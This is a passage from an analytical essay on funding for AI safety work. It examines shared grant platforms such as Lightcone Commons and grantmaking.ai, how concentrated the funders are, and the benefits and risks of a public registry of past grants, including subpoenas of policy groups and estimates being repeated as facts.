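A funder can still leave a popular project off its list and hope that the others pay for it. Lightcone Commons acknowledges that its algorithm isn't perfect but calls it "good enough". The algorithm is better suited to this problem than a registry, which records payments after funders have stopped waiting for each other to pay.

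Funders can also use conditional pledges, which don't need any software. Jaan Tallinn tentatively offered Lightcone Commons $10 million for its first round if other funders put in another $10 million. According to Manifund, the others on the launch list had offered about $14.3 million, so their offers nominally met his condition. An IATI record has no code for an offer like Tallinn's.

### One application for many funders

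Lightcone Commons puts the average wait for a decision on a charitable grant at more than six months, and describes projects applying to dozens of funders with a different version of their case for each. It is selling a solution, and some AI safety funders are already much faster. BlueDot's application for a rapid grant takes about 15 minutes. But even short forms use up a lot of time when most applications fail. grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for 33 grants. If each took two hours, applicants spent about 35 hours for every grant awarded:

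(581 × 2) ÷ 33 = 35

Applicants could save much of that time if several funders read the same form. In 2023 the Nonlinear Network offered a single application to more than 30 AI safety funders, but there seems to be little public evidence of how much funding it led to. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, anyone who applies for a quick "speculation grant" is also entered in the next main round.

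Lightcone Commons has gone further by importing live applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. It emails applicants so they can edit their entries, and anyone who applies can keep updating the same document for later rounds. Astralis and Macroscopic use one form for their joint call, which they expect to take under an hour for someone who already has a project in mind.

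These arrangements save time without needing a record of past grants. A registry could still help applicants send fewer hopeless applications by showing which funders have supported similar work.

### More funders, more to coordinate

When one organisation gives nearly all the money, it can coordinate most grants internally. AI safety was close to that position in 2025, when Coefficient Giving gave $409 million of the $566 million in Manifund's funder bulletin, or 72%. Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to give about $1 billion of $1,852 million in 2026, or 54%.

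Economists often summarise concentration like this with an "effective number" of funders. It is the number of equal-sized funders that would make the money as concentrated as it really is. To find it, square each funder's share of the total, add up the squares and divide one by the result:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of squared shares)

| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Money listed | $566 million | $1,852 million |
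| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Effective number of funders | 1.8 | 3.0 |

The sum of squared shares is also the chance that two dollars picked at random came from the same funder. The chance that they came from different funders was 46% in 2025 and should rise to 67% in 2026, so a funder who knows only its own grants will miss more of the total funding.

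The number of relationships between funders grows even faster. The bulletin gives 2025 figures for eight funders, which form 28 possible pairs, and 2026 figures for 13, which form 78. Not every pair needs to coordinate, since some funders, such as BlueDot and the OpenAI Foundation, rarely compete to fund the same person. But as the number of pairs grows, private phone calls become a less reliable way to keep everyone informed.

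These figures are rough. Manifund gives no total for Astralis in 2025, and adding $20 million for it would lower Coefficient Giving's share to 70%. The $1 billion for 2026 covers catastrophic risks in general, including engineered diseases. If only $700 million went to AI safety, the share would be 45% and the effective number 3.9. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate based partly on grants the foundation hadn't yet listed.

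One donor's money can also appear in more than one row. Dustin Moskovitz funds both Coefficient Giving and part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Counting his $29 million in that round with Coefficient Giving's money raises the largest share to 56% and lowers the effective number to 2.9.

The result also depends on which funders are counted. Humanity AI (2026) has announced $10 million for community groups that want to shape how AI is built and governed. Manifund's table omits it, presumably because it focuses on education, work and the arts rather than catastrophic risks. A broader definition of AI governance would include it and probably many other funders.

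More funders may not mean more independent money. The OpenAI Foundation and employees of AI companies are heavily exposed to the value of those companies, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are as well. Many of the expected new donors would be too. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of money depended on AI companies selling shares to the public, and Chen notes that Anthropic has since done so.

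If AI share prices crashed, several funders might cut their grants at once. Records of past grants show which projects rely entirely on donors whose wealth could fall at the same time. A more cautious donor could offer those projects a reserve.

### What the first platforms have achieved

grantmaking.ai opened its first round in June 2026 with $1 million from the donor Anton Makiievskyi. It offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and promised decisions by 28 July. Three people reviewed the applications: the AI researcher Gavin Leech, the trader Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, who runs the research training programme MATS. Anyone could comment on a project, and the organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away.

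The round closed in July. It gave its whole $1 million to 33 of the 581 applicants (about 6%), an average of $30,303 each. According to Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91 projects and the organisers screened out 143.

At least 58 projects therefore had a reviewer's endorsement but got no money from the round. At the average grant size, funding 58 more would have cost about $1.76 million, less than 0.1% of what Manifund expects funders to give in 2026. If other donors found these projects on the site and funded them, that would be good evidence for publishing open applications, but no count of such grants appears to be public. Some of the projects may have received money through Lightcone Commons, which imported grantmaking.ai's applications.

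The organisers had hoped to give about $1 million a month if the first round went well. In a retrospective on 14 August, they wrote that they had "many ideas for the future" but that plans would take time, and by 1 November they had not announced a second round. They had shown that a small team could distribute $1 million quickly and mostly in public, but had not yet shown that other donors would use the site to choose their own grants.

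Lightcone Commons has attracted far more money, and has now decided its first round and published a report on it. The prediction market company Manifold Markets announced that funders on the platform had "decided to collectively grant" it $275,000, the kind of shared decision the software is meant to produce. But Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund were already giving to AI safety before they joined, so the size of the round doesn't show that their money went to better projects.

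Lightcone Commons is unusually well placed to test whether shared evaluations change funders' decisions, because every funder enters a list of preferences and can revise it after reading other people's evaluations. It could compare each funder's first list with its final one and publish how much money moved, without naming any project. It would also need to ask funders why they made changes, since some will have made them only because another funder was willing to pay.

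### Why the break-even sum proves little

Suppose a registry cost $500,000 a year, which would pay for a few staff and their software. Compared with the money that Manifund expects funders to give in 2026, that is tiny:

$500,000 ÷ $1.85 billion = 0.03%

The registry would pay for itself if it made the year's grants 0.03% more useful on average, or if it prevented one completely wasted grant of $500,000. Almost any cheap project looks worthwhile by this method, though, because its cost is divided by $1.85 billion, and most of that money would go to the same places with or without a registry.

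A fairer calculation counts only the grants that the registry would change. If it influenced decisions about 1% of the money, or $18.5 million, those grants would have to become 2.7% more useful to cover the registry's $500,000 cost. If it influenced 0.1%, they would have to become 27% more useful. If no funder changed a decision, the whole $500,000 would be wasted. Aid donors published data on hundreds of billions of dollars of spending, but nobody could show that this changed where the money went.

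The fees funders are willing to pay are some guide to what they find useful. Lightcone Commons adds a 3% platform fee to grants, which would come to $1.35 million on a $45 million round if everyone paid in full. The real figure is lower because it gives discounts to large donors and waived the fee for the Long-Term Future Fund. Even half the full amount would exceed the assumed cost of the registry, though the service handles only about a fortieth of the year's AI safety funding. Some funders evidently value help with coordination when it comes with applications, evaluations and a way to share the cost of grants.

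### Are skilled grantmakers the real shortage?

Sceptics of a registry can argue that funders already have more information than they have time to use. The funders in Manifund's bulletin have about 140 full-time AI safety staff in total, including operations staff at some of the larger funders, or one for every $13 million of expected giving in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people on its AI resilience team, which is more than $80 million per person. As of March 2026, perhaps only 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants full time.

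Good proposals at Coefficient Giving have reportedly waited in a queue, or failed, because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. The foundation paused its open call for AI governance proposals partly so that staff could look for projects themselves. Other grantmakers have the same problem. ACX Grants, a programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten that funds many causes besides AI, had 654 applicants in 2025 and funded 42. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) explains that some unfunded applicants had great ideas, but the evaluators couldn't study them in enough depth to feel comfortable supporting them.

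A longer list of applicants would add to such a backlog. Building the registry could also worsen the shortage of grantmakers if it employed people who would otherwise make grants, and one capable grantmaker may be worth more to the field than the $500,000.

Shared evaluations are a better answer to this objection than shared grant records. Habryka advises funders to allow about 50 hours if they want to choose projects themselves, but about 10 if they read the evaluators' work and decide whom to trust. A funder who brings a trusted evaluator could finish in two or three hours. Habryka expects each evaluator to need at least 40 to 50 hours at the start, but several funders can then rely on the same evaluation.

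The platforms may also bring in new grantmakers. Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2% of the money they direct. On a $45 million round, that is up to $900,000 in total, or an average of $60,000 for each of the 15 evaluators it had confirmed. The grantmaking.ai budgets for good commenters gave unknown people a way to prove their judgement. A registry could help by recording who chose each grant, as Manifund does for its regrantors. Donors could then look up a person's earlier choices before trusting them with a budget.

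The field may be short of good projects rather than evaluation. In the comments on grantmaking.ai's launch post, one person told a potential applicant that there seemed to be plenty of funding and "not enough great applicants". The 58 endorsed projects that missed out suggest otherwise, although a reviewer can endorse a project without thinking it great. If good projects are scarce, neither a registry nor a faster review will help much, and Coefficient Giving's search for founders makes more sense.

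Large funders can also coordinate without a registry because they already talk to each other. Besides the joint call by Astralis and Macroscopic, Schmidt Sciences ran a call worth up to $10 million on multi-agent safety in 2026 with Google DeepMind and three other organisations. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. In private, funders can discuss grants they are still considering and their doubts about applicants, which they would be unlikely to put in a public database.

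Those conversations don't help people outside them. An AI company employee who has just sold shares and wants to give away $500,000 may not know anyone at Coefficient Giving. But that donor can apply to join Lightcone Commons, which asks funders to join only if they see a real chance of giving at least $50,000 in a round. Members can read every application and nearly every evaluation before they commit any money. That access is far more useful for choosing a project this month than a complete public history of grants.

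A public registry would mainly serve people who can't get into such a platform or don't want to pay for it, including small donors, applicants deciding where to apply, and researchers studying the field as a whole. It could list past grants and, where applicants agree, their remaining funding needs. Funders' unfinished plans and frank opinions of applicants are more likely to stay accurate in a closed system, because funders can write them without worrying about who else will read them.

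## What harm could a public registry do, and what would limit it?

Besides small donors and applicants, the users of a public registry would include companies fighting a regulation, political campaigners and journalists, some of whom already search for the donors behind AI safety groups. The registry could also mislead well-meaning readers, for instance by making a guess look like a payment. Most of these problems have easy remedies, though some remedies make another problem worse.

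### Exposure of groups and individuals

The clearest case came in 2025, when Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers used the lawsuit to demand documents from nonprofits that had criticised the company, at least seven by NBC's count. One was the Midas Project, a watchdog whose founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee. The subpoena sought every source of the group's funding, with dates and amounts, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). A grant registry would have given OpenAI much of that information without a subpoena.

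OpenAI also demanded communications that no registry would contain. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that it sought the Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode, said a sheriff served him at home with a demand for his messages about SB 53, a California law on AI company transparency that Encode had helped draft. Calvin called this intimidation, and one of OpenAI's senior staff wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to uncover conflicts of interest and ties to competitors.

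The Midas Project said it had never taken Musk's money, but Johnston later said that insurance brokers had refused to cover the group because of news coverage about the subpoena, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit and foundation leaders were uneasy about OpenAI's restructuring.

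A registry might have helped these groups or hurt them. Johnston said he would have told OpenAI who funded him if it had asked, and a public list of grants might have removed the pretext. The lawyers might also have used the list to choose which donors to subpoena next. OpenAI made at least one bad guess without good information. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI suspected a link between Musk and another critic, CANI, because CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple who owned the house had named the company after the street.

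Political critics rely more directly on lists of grants. Fortune (2025) reports that in November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors. In September 2026, Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) made a similar argument about allies of the AI company Anthropic. Four days later, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety experts to a "censorship industry" and criticised some of them individually, citing one researcher's past fellowship and the political views of the chief executive of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

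Those complaints were about people's careers and opinions, so they show that opponents single out individuals, but not that grant records lead them to do it. A registry would make it faster to find people to single out. Manifund already offers its Trace database as a spreadsheet and through an interface for AI assistants, and an assistant could match the name on a $5,000 grant with years of old forum posts. The record can also reveal private plans by itself. For example, an employer may learn from a career transition grant that an employee is planning to leave.

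Staying out of a registry doesn't protect anyone from officials who can demand records. In July 2026, a US House committee subpoenaed a left-wing activist group in New York for information about its donors and grant recipients, according to *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena* (Sundaram, 2026). The group works on causes other than AI policy, but the committee could demand the same kind of information from an AI policy group.

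### Should policy groups have to say who pays them?

A group that tries to change the law has a weaker claim to privacy than a student on a training grant. Legislators who take its advice need to know whether its backers would profit. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know who funded its critics and whether those backers held stakes in its competitors. The question is fair, although OpenAI had an obvious interest in discrediting the groups. Even Calvin, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, conceded that OpenAI could perhaps have claimed good faith if it had done no more than write to Encode's corporate address to ask about its funders and contact with Musk.

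Disclosure rules also differ between the two sides of the debate over AI regulation. Technology investors and AI companies have put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes many AI regulations. American law requires such a committee to name its donors, but doesn't require the same of a public charity that argues for regulation.

The case for disclosure is just as strong for organisations that evaluate AI companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, by itbb, examines SaferAI, which rates these companies' safety practices. SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led an early $124 million investment in Anthropic and is an observer on its board. An Anthropic researcher also advises on the ratings method. itbb accepts that SaferAI's three downgrades suggest it isn't simply friendly. But a medical institute with similar ties to a drug company would have to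 disclose them whatever its results, and no regulator requires this in AI safety.

Reporters already disclose some funding ties when they can find them. Stan told readers that Redwood Research, which had investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Readers can consider the grant when judging Redwood's findings, though it doesn't make those findings wrong.

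Some funders say they are independent. The Astralis Foundation says it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and that no single donor dominates its fund. Coefficient Giving says donating its shares in AI companies keeps its policy funding free of any financial interest in them. These statements would be more convincing if outsiders could check them against a list of donors or investments.

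A registry could therefore have stricter rules for organisations that lobby, advise governments or evaluate AI companies, and name both the organisations and their funders. People on small grants could stay anonymous unless the grant pays them to do one of those things. Hiding the name of everyone who receives a small grant from BlueDot Impact, for example, would barely affect the picture of where the money goes, because those grants amount to about 0.5% of what Manifund expects funders to give in 2026.

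Naming policy groups will still expose some of them to attack. A funder that publishes a grant to a group with one employee could add enough money for insurance and a lawyer. These expenses would use up part of a small grant, but the group would be much better prepared for a subpoena.

### Rules for leaving things out

Aid agencies can face greater dangers, since an armed group might use a project's published location to find it. IATI lets publishers withhold sensitive information, and its list of document types includes an "exclusions policy" in which a publisher can explain what it leaves out and why. A publisher can omit a whole project or only the risky details, such as the address or the local partner's name. Omitting only the details is usually better because the project's money still appears in the total.

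Such a policy could become an excuse to hide anything embarrassing. Publish What You Fund has a test for this, which it applies to international bodies that freedom of information laws don't cover. A disclosure policy earns a third of the available points for each of the following:

- It makes openness the rule, so that the organisation needs a compelling reason to withhold something.
- Its exceptions for commercial information and internal discussions each protect a defined interest from harm, and give way when the public interest is greater.
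- It lets people appeal to a body that includes outsiders and has the power to decide.

An organisation that can withhold anything at its own discretion fails the first part, however good the rest of its policy is. The appeal matters too, since Honig, Lall and Parks found better project ratings only where outsiders could challenge a refusal. For a small registry, two or three volunteers from outside the field's main funders could hear appeals. They would spend a few days on this each year and would have to keep what they read confidential.

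AI safety funders have mostly made their own rules. *We're building grantmaking.ai* says the site will leave out any person, organisation or project that asks. That is generous to individuals, but it would also let a lobbying group opt out to hide an awkward donor. The site fills in profiles from public sources before inviting their subjects to claim them, so it may list people who have never heard of it. It then invites organisations to add details such as how long their money will last. Donors need that figure, but if it became public, an opponent could use it to time a lawsuit.

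The Long-Term Future Fund let recipients opt out of its public reports but still counted their grants. The 52 grants it left out in one period averaged about $27,000, which suggests that many went to individuals or small projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund said only that it listed "most" of its final recommendations for one of its earlier rounds.

A registry could go further than either fund by giving each anonymous grant its own entry, with a rounded amount, the quarter, the type of work and a code for the reason it is anonymous. The entry would need to be vague, because the field is so small that "$31,250 for an interpretability student in Prague" might identify one person.

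Evaluators may also want anonymity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of its twelve evaluators and says the other three chose not to be identified. In 2026, two of the twelve were anonymous. Anonymity protects evaluators from pressure by rejected applicants, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether an evaluator has ties to an applicant. The fund has to check for those ties itself, and it should tell readers how it does so.

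All of this has to happen before publication, because anyone can copy Trace, and deleting a name from the site doesn't delete it from those copies. A registry could write to individuals first and wait a few weeks for an answer. At five minutes per grant, doing this for all of BlueDot's 1,276 grants would take about 106 hours of work.

### Scrutiny falls on the funders who publish

Weiss-Blatt called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor to the groups she mapped, according to Fortune. She was right, but it was also the easiest donor to study because it published its grants database. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it accounted for 69% of what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025, but 89% of the money that funders are known to have itemised. A critic who used only itemised grants would overstate its share and miss the Astralis Foundation.

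If openness attracts attacks, other funders have a reason to publish less. No AI safety funder seems to have cited attacks as its reason for publishing less, although some information has disappeared. When Lightcone Commons launched in July 2026, it gave tentative amounts for each funder in its first round, including two anonymous donors. Manifund reports that by November the site gave amounts for only two of the funders and no longer mentioned the anonymous donors. The donors may have wanted more privacy, or the early figures may have been out of date.

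A registry can treat funders more evenly by listing every known one, including those that publish nothing. The entries for those funders would note that they don't publish and give an estimate of their giving, if one exists. Trace already includes estimates for funders that don't report, and these create their own problems.

### Estimates that people repeat as facts

Manifund calls its estimates "best guesses" and refers readers to an essay titled *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*. Calling them guesses is candid, but people who copy the numbers often leave out that caveat.

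A compiler can copy a number correctly and still mislabel it. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* (2026) lists the fund's revenue as $34.3 million, but that is the total in grants the fund recommended in 2025, not all of which had necessarily been paid. The site's own check in March 2026 marked the figure "unverifiable", and the site shows that result next to the number, which is more than most compilers do.

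Political campaigners have a reason to use the largest number available. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a *New York Post* article on a Bull Moose Project report, which said that donors centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. Trace's total, including guesses, had reached only $3.5 billion by November 2026. Coefficient Giving funds about a dozen causes, so the report's figures may include money unrelated to AI.

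To limit the damage, a registry should label each estimate as an estimate in the same row as the number, give a range and name whoever made it. Guesses for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's giving in 2026 run from $25 million to $40 million, and a reader who sees both figures is less likely to treat either as exact. The headline total should leave estimates out unless the reader chooses to add them. This would make the total too low, which campaigners might also exploit, but it would include only amounts that have a source.

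### Would funders copy one another?

A donor with little time may treat another funder's grant as proof that a project is good. If several donors do this, a project can have many backers, only one or two of whom have studied it.

Suppose each funder has a 40% chance of mistakenly approving a certain bad project. If three funders judge it independently, the chance that all of them fund it is:

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

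If the third funder backs anything the first two have funded, the chance rises to:

0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

If eight of ten funders copy the first two, the chance that all ten endorse the project is still 16%, compared with about 0.01% if each judged for itself. The project would appear to have ten independent endorsements when it had only two.

There is little direct evidence that AI safety funders copy each other in this way, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund lets early decisions shape later ones. About 40 people can approve quick "speculation grants", and winning one guarantees a place in the next main round. According to the fund, more than 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. This is a sensible way to screen applications, and the later evaluators can still reject them, but one person's quick decision strongly influences which applications they consider.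 Information about other donors can also lead donors to spread their money more widely, as in the Malawi experiment, where politicians avoided schools that already had aid.

Funders can avoid being swayed by one another by writing down their own view of a project before looking up who else supports it. A registry could help by recording whether a funder investigated a grant itself or relied on someone else's judgement. Funders might not always answer honestly, and the extra field would take them time, but it would make it easy to spot a project that ten funders backed and only one investigated.

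### Public rejections and scores

grantmaking.ai promised to publish all applications, reviews and decisions. Its first round turned down 548 applicants, many of them in public. They included at least 58 with a reviewer's endorsement, who probably lost only because the money ran out. A donor who sees "not funded" next to a name may assume that something was wrong with the project.

When a reader asked about possible harms, the site's makers acknowledged that public criticism could hurt people and projects. They hadn't decided how to handle negative comments, but were considering having AI screen them or showing them only to verified funders. They also worried about poor reviews, popularity contests and applicants gaming the platform, but thought these problems "manageable with effort and iteration". They may be right, but one round of $1 million is weak evidence, because applicants will have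 more reason to recruit their friends as reviewers when more money is at stake.

Agencies could game the Aid Transparency Index by publishing a few showcase projects to look open, so Publish What You Fund's manual survey gives zero points for information that covers only "selected projects" or "case studies". Even so, agencies' scores have slipped between assessments. In AI safety, a single score for each project would be the easiest to game. Written reviews are harder to fake, especially if reviewers have to declare their ties to the applicant, but they take time from grantmakers, who are already scarce.

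A registry of past grants doesn't need to name rejected applicants. Each funder could publish how many applications it turned down, and how many of those were out of scope, too weak, or good enough to fund if it had more money. Researchers who want to compare rejected applicants with successful ones could ask for the names in confidence. Without public names, other donors would lack a quick way to learn that another funder had already considered a project, although they could ask the applicant.

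### A grant that disappeared from the list

On 30 September 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced the recommendations from its main round. Three days later it publicly withdrew one of them, saying it had since learned of public statements by the researcher that went against its values. The researcher had already received a speculation grant, but the funders would not pay the rest of the recommended money. The fund's page no longer lists the recommendation.

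Anyone who copied the page on 1 October has a record of a grant that won't be paid in full. Anyone who copied it two weeks later has no sign that the fund ever recommended it. A status history would show the whole sequence:

| Date | Status |
|---|---|
| Before 30 September 2026 | Speculation grant paid |
| 30 September 2026 | Further money recommended |
| 3 October 2026 | Rest of the recommendation withdrawn by the funders |

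With a history for every grant, readers could also see how much of the $1.45 million fall in the round's total came from this withdrawal.

The episode also shows a benefit of publishing, since the fund learned of the statements after it announced the recommendation. But a permanent entry could do lasting damage to the researcher. The registry could use a neutral code such as "withdrawn by funder" and leave the reasons on the funder's site. It would need a separate code for grants that the recipient turned down.

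In an earlier case, the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on risks from AI, wrote a letter of intent to a Swedish foundation about a media project. The institute then found through its checks that the foundation didn't share its values, and in November 2022 it said there would be no grant. It paid nothing, but later had to explain publicly that it had made the decision well before anyone inquired. Dated registry entries made at the time would have let outsiders check when it decided.

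Keeping old entries takes very little storage, but someone has to notice when funders edit their pages, which they often do without announcing it. Software could save a copy of each funder's page every week and show the differences to a person, who would decide what had happened.

### Who should run it?

Manifund is the obvious candidate to run the registry because it has already done much of the work. It runs Trace, writes the most detailed public guide to AI safety funders, and houses grantmaking.ai, which Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, advises. But Manifund also makes grants and asks donors to give through its platform. It therefore competes for donations with some of the funders it describes, while others, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, give through it.

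That gives Manifund a reason to favour its own projects or treat its partners leniently, although there is no public sign that it has. Manifund publishes Trace's code, so a rival could check its work or build its own version from a copy. A harder problem is that funders may not want to share confidential details with an organisation that makes grants in the same field. Manifund has about two full-time staff for its AI safety grantmaking, too few to keep these roles convincingly separate.

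IATI divides the work between several organisations, so no single donor can quietly change the rules to suit itself. Its members set the budget and plans, outside bodies host its staff and run its technology, and a separate group ranks the donors.

Some of IATI's members publish late or incomplete data and help decide how strictly to judge it. Donors pay most of the fees, which gives them more influence than their votes alone would. The arrangement is also expensive to copy.

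AI safety could manage with much less. Manifund could keep running Trace under a small board that has its own budget and includes a funder, a recipient and someone with no stake in the field. The board would decide on exclusions and corrections, including any that concern Manifund's own grants. Another organisation could keep a full copy of Trace in case Manifund closed or lost interest. The board should avoid relying on one donor, although that will be difficult because Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the field's money.

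The table below rates each failure, using rough judgements. "Evidence" means the failure has already happened in aid or AI safety, and "reasoning" means it is plausible but there seems to be no documented case.

| Failure | Likelihood | Harm | Remedy and its cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents target policy groups | High | Medium to high | Money for lawyers and insurance, from the grant budget | Evidence of attacks; reasoning that a registry would add to them |
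| Individuals on small grants become searchable | High | Usually low, occasionally severe | Anonymous entries; about five minutes per grant | Reasoning |
| Groups use exclusions to hide awkward donors | Medium | Medium | Written tests and outside appeals; a few days a year | Reasoning |
| Open funders attract most of the scrutiny | High | Medium | Entries for silent funders; more estimates | Evidence of scrutiny; reasoning that funders would publish less |
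| People quote estimates or mislabelled figures as facts | High | Low to medium | Ranges and labels in the same row; a lower headline total | Evidence |
| Funders copy one another | Medium | Medium | Independent judgements first; slower decisions | Reasoning |
| Rejections mark applicants | Medium | Medium | Totals instead of names; less for donors to learn from | Reasoning |
| Applicants or publishers game scores | High if there are scores | Medium | Written reviews and declared ties; reviewers' time | Evidence from aid that scores shape behaviour; reasoning for AI safety |
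| Withdrawn grants stay in copies or vanish | High | Low to medium | Dated status history; weekly checks | Evidence |
| The keeper favours itself or its partners | Low to medium | High | Separate board and budget; some delay | Reasoning |
| Records go out of date | Very high | Medium | Regular reminders to funders; permanent staff | Evidence from aid and AI safety |
| Few people use the registry | High | Wasted money | A trial with real decisions; a few weeks' work | Evidence from aid |
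| Funding runs out | Medium | High | Several donors and a spare copy; more fundraising | Evidence from the Aid Transparency Index |
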